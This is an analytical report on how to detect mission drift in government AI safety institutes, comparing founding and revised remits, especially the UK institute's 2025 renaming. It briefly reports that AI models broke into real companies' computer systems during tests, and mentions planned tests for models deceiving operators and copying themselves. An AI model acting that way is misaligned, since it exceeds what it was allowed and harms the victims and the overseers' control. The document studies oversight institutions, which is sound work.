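# Indicators for detecting mission drift in government AI safety bodies

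## The bodies and the purposes they were founded for

An AI safety body is a government institute or office whose stated task includes understanding, testing or regulating the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) listed eleven by September 2026, including institutes in France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India and an office of the European Union. Germany was setting up its own at the time. Some of these bodies have since changed their names, and others are now part of government plans for economic growth or national security. It is hard to tell from outside whether their work has also changed.

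Mission drift is a lasting movement of a body's actual work away from its founding purpose, whether or not anyone formally changed its mandate. For example, an institute founded to study AI accidents has drifted if, three years later, its staff spend nearly all their time helping the police trace fraud, even if its charter is unchanged. A body's mandate is the sum of its legal authority, instructions and resources. If a minister asks an institute to test chatbots for knowledge of chemical weapons and pays for the chemists, the testing is part of its mandate. If the next budget cuts the chemists, the mandate has shrunk, even though the institute's written legal authority and instructions are the same.

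The word "drift" implies blame, which the facts may not support. A body can move away from its original purpose because AI models have gained new abilities, because the law bars it from certain work, or because it cannot hire. Any judgment about drift therefore has to start from a record of what the founders wanted.

### Why governments founded them

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced models. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which they announced in November, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The governments at the summit signed a declaration that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, chiefly from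 highly capable general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). They were concerned about both deliberate misuse and unintended failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why the state set up an institute when companies and universities were already studying AI risks. Developers tested their own models, but they followed no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Tests that involve national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Officials also had to understand the technology better before they could write effective rules for it. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

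The institute's first tasks were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The government also wrote that the institute would not regulate, designate any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

Ten countries and the European Union agreed on a common description of such bodies at a second summit in Seoul, six months after Bletchley. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May, commends public or government-backed institutions that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The ten countries included the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not India or China.

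Because of the "and/or", the description fits an institute that only writes guidance for companies as well as one that tests unreleased models in its own laboratory, so the Statement cannot be used to show that either has strayed. It also created no duties. The signatories listed steps that they "may" take together, such as sharing information about models, exchanging tests and monitoring harms and incidents, and they stated an ambition to build an international network. The Statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, which is broader. In the UK government's published text of the Declaration, the leaders support safety institutes, research programmes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies", so regulators such as the EU's office were included from the beginning.

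### The bodies and their legal footing

The UK institute is part of a government department, and its access to models depends on companies choosing to cooperate, as Wählisch points out. Araujo and colleagues thought its place in government gave it some indirect leverage, since a company that refused access would risk stronger measures later. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025.

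The European Union's AI Office can go further because the EU AI Act gives it legal powers. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the office supervises the duties the Act places on makers of general-purpose AI models, while national market surveillance authorities have their own enforcement functions. Araujo and colleagues' description of the office as regulating the whole AI market in the Union is therefore too broad.

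Japan's institute, J-AISI, supports the government by surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drawing up standards. According to slides it published in July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, with a council under the Cabinet Office to review government policy. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre.

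France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) also brings together existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models and support regulation. In *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025), Inria's AI programme director, Fabien Le Voyer, stressed that INESIA, unlike other countries' institutes, works within the AI Act and covers many kinds of AI system, including ones that are neither generative nor advanced.

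The most recent institute is Germany's DE-AISI, which the country's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create around two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). The interior and digital ministries lead the project, according to a news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the British institute as a model. Its full remit is still unsettled.

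| Body | Founding date | Parent | Legal form | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the department | No |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Office within the Commission | Yes, makers of general-purpose AI models |
| J-AISI (Japan) | February 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry; Digital Agency | Secretariat inside the IPA, a government agency for information technology | No |
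| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Designated May 2024 | The Infocomm Media Development Authority announced the designation | Existing centre with a new task | Its listed activity in 2024 was research |
| INESIA (France) | 31 January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security; Directorate General for Enterprise | No legal personality; joint work of four existing bodies | No; it supports the regulators |
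| DE-AISI (Germany) | Decision 8 June 2026; launch 31 August 2026 | Interior and digital ministries | Virtual institution; permanent form undecided | No |

The two German authorities at the core of DE-AISI have their own enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues expect this to make AI companies wary, since they might fear that information they volunteer to the institute will reach an official who can act on it.

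South Korea's institute was probably founded between October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues did not include it in their count of seven jurisdictions, and February 2025, when LNE named South Korea as a member of the international network. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the UK institute as the model for South Korea's and Singapore's. India's institute is also later than the October 2024 count. Wählisch lists it, but the Japan AI Safety Institute did not include India among the ten network members it named in July 2026.

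The purpose of China's counterpart is harder to identify. In autumn 2024, Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network that brought together several Chinese organisations but seemed to have little government involvement. Its website was only in English, and they could not tell whether the projects listed there came from the network or were work its members would have done anyway. Without a government text that sets the network's task, or output that clearly belongs to it, outsiders have no founding purpose to compare later work with. Drift could occur without any public sign, so the absence of signs would not show that the network had kept to its purpose.

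### The first-wave classification as a baseline

Measuring drift requires a baseline, a dated record of how things stood at the start. The most useful one for these bodies as a group is the October 2024 paper by Araujo and colleagues. They placed the British, American and Japanese institutes in a "first wave" because each was a technical government institution with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They considered Singapore's and Canada's bodies potentially similar to these three. They marked France's as a possible new trend because the French government had put other aims, above all innovation, ahead of safety in its approach to AI.

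"Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. Research is mostly empirical study of how advanced systems behave and how to make them safer. Standards are the guidelines and protocols through which an institute influences what companies and other agencies do. Cooperation covers the links between government, industry and society, and between institutes in different countries. All three involve evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves in areas of risk. The categories are fairly close to the Seoul wording of research, testing and guidance, with cooperation added.

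The three institutes filled these functions unevenly. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and showed some signs of having started. Japan's institute (J-AISI) had announced that it would do no research and development, and it planned to draw on tests from partner institutes abroad. The number of new tests J-AISI had invented by 2026 would therefore be a poor indicator of whether it had drifted from its mission.

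The AI Office was classified separately from the first-wave institutes, as a body of the same period with a different design, because it regulates. It resembled the institutes in many other ways. It had a unit for AI safety, treated evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity and represented the EU at meetings of the institutes. But the institutes influence standards indirectly, while the AI Office sets rules that feed into law. A year with few research papers would be a poor one for the British institute, but at the AI Office it might only mean that staff were busy supervising companies, so the office's use of its powers is the better gauge.

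The paper has limits as a baseline, some of which Araujo and colleagues acknowledged when they called it a simplified snapshot. It relies largely on what the institutes published about themselves within about a year of their founding, when much of their work was still planned. The French body it covers is an AI Evaluation Center, not INESIA, which the government launched three months later. For INESIA, DE-AISI and the institutes in South Korea and India, the comparison has to start from their own later founding texts.

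### Safety, security and promotion

Most claims that a body has drifted concern its scope. Safety scope covers harm from AI whatever its origin, including accidents, social harms and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways people cannot readily stop. The dpa-AFX news report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives two examples of accidents: a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late, and a medical system that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray. Security scope covers hostile use of AI and threats to the state, such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime. It would include testing whether a model could help a gang break into a bank's network.

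Safety and security overlap. Testing whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon is safety work because it concerns a grave harm that could come from an AI system, and security work because a hostile person would have to cause that harm. The UK institute planned such tests from the outset, under the heading of dual-use capabilities, and the UK government wrote in the founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

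Recent incidents have further blurred the line between security and safety. When Germany's institute opened, dpa-AFX noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests, without anyone having planned it. To the victim, this is a cyber-attack, but because no hostile person directed it, it is also an accident and arguably a small case of lost control. Germany has assigned security to the BSI and safety to the BNetzA, so an incident of this kind would fall to both agencies.

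A rise in security work is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from safety. The UK institute's founding paper lists four areas for early evaluations. Two of them, dual-use capabilities and the strength of a system's safeguards, largely concern both safety and security. The other two, loss of control and societal impacts such as biased outputs, manipulation and harm to privacy, can occur without an attacker. If the institute ran more tests on weapons and hacking while its work on bias and loss of control held steady, it would have expanded its security work without giving up any of its founding purpose. The case for drift would depend on a lasting decline in its work on societal impacts and loss of control.

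Promotion is work to speed the development, adoption or export of AI, such as a subsidy that helps small factories buy AI software. It would run against the purpose of some safety bodies, but several governments tied safety to growth during the founding period. The signatories in Seoul called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", and the UK government expected its institute to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI". In France, LNE presented public trust as a condition for the wide use of AI.

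Japan went furthest in this direction. It founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, and the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy for that year put "enhancing competitiveness" and ensuring safety under a single heading and designated J-AISI as the country's central institution for AI safety. In slides from July 2026, J-AISI describes its goal as a framework that balances promoting innovation with reducing risk, but the slides alone cannot prove what the founders intended. The 2024 strategy is better evidence, although it is a plan for the whole government and its list of measures treats innovation and safety as separate items. It does establish that J-AISI developed within a competitiveness policy, so a Japanese official who praises innovation in 2026 is repeating a theme from the institute's first year.

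Critics in 2024 complained that the first wave of institutes specialised too much and might neglect national competitiveness and innovation, or fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues thought that a second wave might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, which could appeal to developing countries. Their example was India, where public discussion centred on health, education and agriculture. The same statement about growth can therefore be a departure from the UK institute's founding aims but consistent with those of the Japanese or Indian institute.

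## How to tell a changed mandate from changed language

Outsiders cannot watch an AI safety body at work, so they have to infer from its charter, budget and number of reports whether its task has changed or only the words for it. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have studied the same problem in other organisations, including health agencies, schools and lenders to the poor.

### Why work departs from its instructions

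Political scientists speak of bureaucratic drift when an agency's policy moves away from what the politicians who created it wanted. Officials usually know more about their field than ministers do, and laws leave them some discretion, so they can pursue aims that the lawmakers did not share. Drift differs from slack, in which officials put in too little effort, although some writers use one term for both. Scientists at an institute would be drifting if they dropped their chemical weapons tests in favour of research they found more interesting, and slacking if they ran the tests carelessly.

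In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast asked whether and how elected politicians can make sure that agencies carry out their intentions. Politicians can oversee an agency by monitoring its officials and rewarding or punishing them. They can also set procedures, such as whom the agency must consult before it decides. A procedure that gives certain groups a say in every decision "stacks the deck" in their favour, and the agency should then keep serving them without constant supervision.

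Procedures do not always have this effect. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, a US public health insurance programme, pays doctors. Although the responsible agency had to publish its proposals and invite comments, it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, but the consultation rule did not ensure that the agency favoured those beneficiaries. A rule that an AI safety body must consult civil society is similarly weak evidence that the body listens to civil society.

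In bureaucratic drift, an agency changes course while the politicians' aims stay the same. An AI safety body can also change course because a new minister redirects it against the wishes of its staff. Both are mission drift if the work permanently departs from the founding purpose, but the evidence differs. A minister's redirection appears first in the institute's instructions or resources and then in its work, whereas a change the staff make on their own appears only in the work.

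Sociologists offer another reason not to rely on official texts. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and declared goals) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders consider it proper, which brings them legitimacy and money. The structure may fit the work badly, so many organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. These organisations keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. A hospital, for example, may count the patients it treats but pay little attention to how many it cures.

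Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find it hard to judge the output, and named government bureaucracies and research units as examples. A government institute for AI research is both. Nobody can easily say how many accidents its tests have prevented, so it is likely to report how many models it tested instead.

Decoupling can mislead an observer because a body may take a new name and keep doing the same work, or take on new work under its old charter. A gap between language and work does not prove bad faith, since Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organizations often work hard to make things run well. Their paper presents a theory, illustrated mostly with examples from schools, hospitals and firms. It gives a reason to check the work itself, but it does not show how large the gap is at a particular institute.

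### Cheap and costly signals

Words are weak evidence because a government that does not mean them can say them just as easily. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an action can be more informative. In his model of the job market, a degree can identify able workers because they find it easier to earn one, even if the course teaches them nothing useful. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, states the general principle in terms of resolve, writing that a costly signal separates resolved people from unresolved ones because the unresolved are unlikely to send it. The British government's renaming of its institute was a weak signal by this standard, since a government can change a name whatever it plans to do with the work.

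*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to governments that make threats or promises to other states. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which they have to pay for whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal.

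Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation both costs money and commits a government by improving its chances in a war. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible, so expense alone cannot prove that a government is sincere.

Quek added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two and sorted all four by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on later events. The examples in the last column are invented.

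| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what happens later? | Example for an AI safety body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | No | The government buys computers for safety tests |
| Instalment | Later | No | The government gives fifty testers permanent contracts |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for backing down | A minister promises parliament a safety law by a fixed date |
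| Reducible | At the time of the signal | Yes, the sender can recover the cost by following through | The government builds a laboratory that pays for itself only if the tests go ahead |

A five-year spending plan is weaker evidence than five years of spending, because the government may stop paying before the plan ends.

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, instalments and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both sinking costs and tying hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader's resolve. These experiments measured what observers believed, not whether those beliefs were correct.

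In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief that used costly signals to judge intentions in AI policy. CSET describes credible signals as pledges that will hurt a government politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, which is close to Fearon's idea of tied hands. For a safety body, money already spent and staff already in post matter at least as much as such pledges, because voters may never notice that a minister has broken a promise about AI testing.

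The absence of a costly signal is harder to interpret. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that signals meant to reassure others are typically costly even for honest senders. A government might therefore sincerely support its safety institute and still decide against sending such a signal. Costly signals are also better evidence of how committed a government is than of what it intends to do. A government that buys a large computing cluster clearly cares about AI, but engineers can use the cluster to test models for dangers or to build products for export.

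### What the microfinance studies found

Researchers have measured mission drift most often in microfinance, the business of lending very small sums to poor people. Critics feared that lenders under pressure to make a profit would turn to better-off customers. The usual measure is average loan size, because poorer people borrow less.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries with data from 1998 to 2008. They used figures collected by outside rating agencies, which they considered more reliable than the lenders' own reports. Besides average loan size, they looked at whether lenders dealt with groups or individuals, worked mainly in the countryside, and had a policy of favouring women. Group loans reach poorer people because the members vouch for one another and need no collateral.

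| Measure | Change, 1999 to 2007 | Change that would suggest drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | −2.2% | Rise |
| Lending method (1 = village, 2 = small group, 3 = individual) | −3.3% | Rise |
| Main market (1 = urban, 2 = rural, 3 = both) | +9.5% | Fall |
| Policy of favouring women | −35% (from 2001) | Fall |

Mersland and Strøm found no evidence of drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan had fallen slightly while income per head in developing countries nearly doubled. Only the policy of favouring women had moved toward drift, and by a large amount.

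That last figure measures declared policy. A lender could drop its policy and still lend to as many women as before, so the fall may reflect changed language. The market score has a different weakness. A village lender that opened branches in towns would go from 2 to 3, raising the average despite its move toward towns.

The sample could also have concealed drift, since lenders with small loans may have joined it late. Mersland and Strøm also compared lenders by age and found that older ones did not make larger loans on average. However, in one of their three main regressions, loan size increased with lender age after they controlled for profits, costs and other factors.

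The regressions also showed the pressures that critics worried about. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per customer made larger loans. The link was stronger for cost, where a rise of one standard deviation went with a rise of 0.85 standard deviations in the average loan, against 0.54 for profit. Mersland and Strøm suggested that lenders had offset the pressure from profit by becoming more efficient. Pressure toward drift is therefore not evidence of drift, and if a minister wants an institute to do more for industry, someone still has to check whether it did.

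An industry average can hide changes at individual microfinance lenders. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) covered 600 lenders in 84 countries in 2007 and reported signs of drift among those that were commercialising quickly, where a shift in the mix of customers had pushed up the average loan. In a later literature review, Serrano-Cinca and colleagues described the debate as still open. They wrote that some lenders had abandoned their mission, but doubted that the industry as a whole had. An average across all AI safety bodies would likewise be weak evidence about any one of them.

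### How a proxy can rise without drift

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, argued that average loan size is a poor proxy (a measurable stand-in) for drift because it can rise for two reasons that fit the mission. Customers who repay their first loan may qualify for a larger one. A lender may also take on better-off customers and use the profit to serve more poor ones (cross-subsidy). Armendáriz and Szafarz speak of drift only if better-off customers crowd out the poor and neither of these reasons applies.

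They built a simple model to show how close drift and cross-subsidy are. A lender has a fixed budget, and each poor customer costs it an amount γ₁. Each better-off customer costs γ₂ + s, where γ₂ is the cost of service after any repayments and s is the smallest loan such a customer will accept. The lender wants to reach as many people as it can, but a better-off customer counts for only a fraction δ of a poor one. The result depends on the cost of the better-off customer:

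- If γ₂ + s is above δγ₁, the lender serves only the poor.
- If γ₂ + s is between 0 and δγ₁, it serves only the better-off, which is mission drift.
- If γ₂ + s is below 0, better-off customers bring in money, and the lender can use it to serve more of the poor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender has a budget of 1,000, a poor customer costs 10, and the lender counts each better-off customer as half a poor one. It can reach 100 poor people. If a better-off customer costs 4, it can reach 250 of them, who count as 125, so it stops serving the poor. If a better-off customer instead brings in 2, five of them pay for one more poor customer. The average loan rises in both cases, even though the lender drops the poor in the first and reaches more of them in the second.

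The model covers a single period and allows loans to the poor to shrink almost to nothing. It can show that drift and cross-subsidy look alike from outside, but not how often each occurs. Armendáriz and Szafarz supported it with figures from real lenders. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation that fights poverty, illiteracy and disease, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian lender whose stated aim was to be a leading provider of financial services. The proxy was nearly the same for both, although their missions were very different.

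The size of a difference also depends on the scale used. Among the ten largest lenders, the four with a declared mission to reduce poverty made loans averaging about $175 in 2007, while the other six averaged $1,065. As a share of national income per head, the 2006 figures were much closer, at about 25% for the first group and 35% for the second. Part of the difference in dollars arose because some lenders worked in richer countries.

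The share of an AI safety body's work that goes to security is a proxy with the same weakness. A defence ministry might pay an institute to test models for hacking skills, and the institute might use the money to buy computers that it also needs for research on loss of control. The share of security work would rise, but the safety research would benefit. An outsider should therefore ask whether the new work is crowding out safety work, just as Armendáriz and Szafarz asked whether poor customers were being crowded out.

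### A five-step test for any indicator

The test below applies to any indicator, whether it concerns money, staff or publications. The example is an invented institute that published 20 reports in its first two years, 8 of them on loss of control or harm to society.

1. Fix the baseline. Write down the founding value, its date and what it includes. The baseline has to be narrow enough for the body to depart from it. *Redefining mission drift in microfinance* discusses ASA, a Bangladeshi lender that defined its target group so widely that most people fitted it. By that definition ASA could change its customers almost completely without drifting. For the invented institute, the baseline is 8 reports in two years.

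2. State the direction that would count as drift, and how large the change must be, before looking at the new figures. Here it might be a fall from 8 reports to 4 or fewer. The direction depends on the body: a low number of new tests would count against the British institute but not against Japan's.

3. Allow for delay. A minister can change a speech overnight, but new money has to wait for a budget, and recruitment takes months. Research takes longer still, so the reports that an institute publishes just after a change of course mostly come from earlier projects. For this institute it would be sensible to skip the first year after the suspected change and then count for two years. A single bad year could be chance.

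4. Name the rival explanation. Write down the most plausible reason for the change other than drift, and find something that would be true if that reason were correct and false if it were not.

5. Say what result would refute drift. If the institute publishes 8 or more reports of similar depth on its original subjects in the later two years, the claim of drift fails, even if it also publishes 40 on cyber-attacks. Someone who would still call this drift is complaining about the new work, which is a different argument.

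### Four rival explanations

New AI capabilities are the most obvious alternative to drift as an explanation for a change in an institute's work. If models learn to break into computer networks, an institute founded to study dangerous models ought to test for that ability. If this explains the change, the new tests should follow evidence of the ability, and institutes in other countries should start similar tests at about the same time. Drift is more likely if the change came before any such evidence, or if the institute gave up work on a risk that had not gone away. Similar changes in other countries are not conclusive, because governments also copy each other's politics.

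As an institute grows, the share of its staff working on a subject can fall even if the amount of work doesn't. Suppose that 10 of an institute's 20 researchers study loss of control, and that three years later 12 of 60 do. The share has fallen from 50% to 20%, but two more people work on the subject than before. Nearly all the new posts went to other subjects. An outsider needs both the share and the number to see that the institute kept its original work but gave priority to something new.

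In a division of labour, as between Germany's two authorities, another agency has taken over a task. To check this explanation, an outsider has to look for staff, money and published work devoted to the task at that agency. If the agency has none of these, the government has probably dropped the task. If it has them, the first body's mandate may well have changed, but the government has not given up the purpose.

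Legal limits, such as the British institute's lack of power to compel companies, can keep a body from doing what its founders hoped. But a limit that existed from the start cannot by itself explain why the work changed later. Something else must have happened, such as a company withdrawing its cooperation or a court reading the law more narrowly. If parliament took a power away, the change has a legal cause and is also a change of mandate.

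More than one explanation can also be true at once. An institute may expand its cyber testing because models have become better at hacking, while a minister uses the occasion to end the institute's research on bias. The models' new capabilities would explain the added testing but not the end of the bias research.

### Combining several clues

Most indicators are too weak to settle the matter alone. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to combine them. It starts from the odds that the mandate has really changed and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

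new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the mandate changed ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that an institute's mandate has changed start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The government then renames the institute. If a renaming is twice as likely when the mandate has changed as when it hasn't, the odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. Next, the budget shifts toward the subject in the new name. If that shift is five times as likely when the mandate has changed, the odds become 10 to 3, or 77%.

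The same method can also lower the probability of a real change. Suppose half of all real changes bring a budget shift, and a tenth of unchanged bodies have one. If the government renames the institute and the budget does not move, the odds of a real change fall from 2:3 to 10:27. The probability is then 27%, close to its starting value.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the renaming and the budget shift are independent evidence, which they are not if both came from one decision. Officials who rename an institute may relabel its budget lines on the same day, and the accounts will then show a shift even if every researcher keeps the same job. In that case, multiplying the ratios counts some of the same evidence twice.

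Counting cases shows the error. Suppose 100 of 400 bodies had a real change of mandate. Governments renamed 60 of these 100 and 90 of the other 300. Budgets shifted at 50 of the bodies whose mandates changed and at 30 of the others. The important number is how many of those shifts happened at renamed bodies.

| Group | Mandate changed | Mandate unchanged | Probability of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
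| All bodies | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| New name | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| New name and budget shift, from separate decisions | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| New name and budget shift, often from one decision | 36 | 27 | 57% |

In the last row, the government had also renamed most of the unchanged bodies that had a budget shift. Among renamed bodies, a budget shift is now only twice as likely with a real change as without one, rather than five times as likely. It therefore raises the odds of a real change from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. Multiplying the odds by five would wrongly give 77%.

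Dates and documents can help show whether two clues share an origin. If a single announcement contains both the new name and the new budget heading, it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence. A budget that parliament debates and approves a year later adds more evidence, especially if it pays for people or equipment the institute did not have before.

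## Founding and revised remit documents

Remit documents set or restate a body's mandate. They include laws, cabinet decisions, ministers' statements and the "about" pages of websites. They are a good place to start looking for mission drift because they are public and usually dated. However, they record only what someone authorised or announced, not the work the body does.

### How to compare two versions

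An analyst can compare the founding text with a later one and mark every task that was added, removed or made more or less prominent. Omissions need the most care. A subject has left the remit if a minister writes that the institute will stop studying it, but a minister who doesn't mention it may have dropped it or may only have wanted a shorter text. An outsider should record the subject as "not mentioned" until another document shows which is true.

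Definitions can also change between versions. Two versions may both promise work on "security", even though the word refers to protecting AI models from hackers in one and to fighting crime in the other.

Some texts are also more binding than others. The table ranks them from the most binding to the least.

| Kind of text | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
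| Decree or other legal decision of an executive | The government or the European Commission | The decision that created the EU AI Office |
| Cabinet decision | A group of ministers | The German National Security Council's decision of June 2026 |
| Ministerial statement | One minister | The UK statement of February 2025 |
| Press release or web page | Officials, often without public notice | The UK institute's list of research areas |

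A change to a document near the top of the table is a more credible signal, since more people had to agree to it. But a document's rank does not measure how much the change matters. For example, a minister's letter that ends a research programme affects an institute more than an act of parliament that renames it.

### The UK institute's remit in 2023 and 2025

The UK institute has no statutory basis, so a minister can rewrite its remit without a vote in Parliament. A planned AI bill would have made it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

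Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented the founding paper to Parliament in November 2023. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

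| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Statement and letter, 24 February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of one of four evaluation areas | Not a focus; other teams in the department deal with it | Removed |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Not a focus | None |
| Privacy, psychological harm, manipulation | Part of the same area as bias | Not mentioned | Silence |
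| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | Part of an evaluation area | Leading examples of the institute's work | Kept and given more prominence |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed, though "cyber-criminality" was | A new criminal misuse team | Added |
| Loss of control | An evaluation area of its own | Risks "from the models themselves" | Kept, in vaguer words |
| Defence and security agencies | A source of expertise | Named partners | Made specific |
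| Who receives the research | The world | Allies | Narrowed |

The clearest change is the removal of bias from the remit. In 2023 the UK government planned to evaluate models for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and gave techniques for finding bias in training data as an example research project. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Kyle (2025) also wrote to Onwurah that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

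He signed both texts on the same day. In the statement he described what the team was already doing and presented its priorities as the ones it had always had. In the letter he described the future, and the words "such as" meant that other social harms could also be dropped. The statement also excludes less. A researcher could test whether changing the applicant's name changes how a chatbot rates a job application, and could argue that this measures the model's behaviour without "deciding what counts as bias". That argument is harder to make under the letter, although an institute can still do some work on a subject that is not its focus.

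The founders never listed freedom of speech as a task. The nearest items in the 2023 paper are disinformation, persuasion and trust in institutions. Kyle was ruling out work that the institute had no instruction to do, so this does not count as a second removal.

Kyle set up a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The remit already covered some work on crime, since the founders wanted to know whether models could help cyber-criminals. The new team extended that work to fraud and sexual abuse, where offenders may need no technical skill and may use AI systems that are far from the most advanced.

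Kyle kept loss of control in the remit, but he described it less precisely and didn't name any ability that the institute would test for. In 2023 the government had listed the abilities it wanted to test for, such as models deceiving human operators, copying themselves without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. In both texts of 24 February, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with these risks.

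The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name ten days earlier, did not include this passage. When the news broke, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle's later texts contradict it. An outsider who read only the press release would have recorded the omission as a removal.

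A smaller change concerns who benefits from the research. The founders wrote that the institute would make its work available to the world. Kyle told Parliament that the government would share the research with its allies. His statement suggests that the government had begun to see the research as a national asset. It does not forbid wider publication, however, and the AI Security Institute still offers its testing software to outside researchers as open source on its current website.

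### Whether the work stayed the same

In the press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, referred to a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its founding, added that its focus had been on security from the start. Elsewhere in the release, officials called the announcement a "reset" and wrote that national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of the UK's approach from that day, although the institute was already fifteen months old.

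The founding paper supports Kyle and Hogarth in part. Weapons, hacking and the strength of safeguards were in the original remit, and the government had put both safety and security in scope. Bias was a small part of that remit, at least on paper. It accounts for two of the six topics listed under societal impacts, one of four evaluation areas, so a minister could honestly say that the institute had never centred on it.

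But "won't change" is too strong. The government had planned work on bias but now ruled it out as a focus, and it added a team with new subjects and a new partner. Meyer also reported that the institute had invited grant applications on social harms, including the risk that AI in transport or the emergency services might reinforce existing biases, so it had begun to act on that part of its remit before Kyle narrowed the remit.

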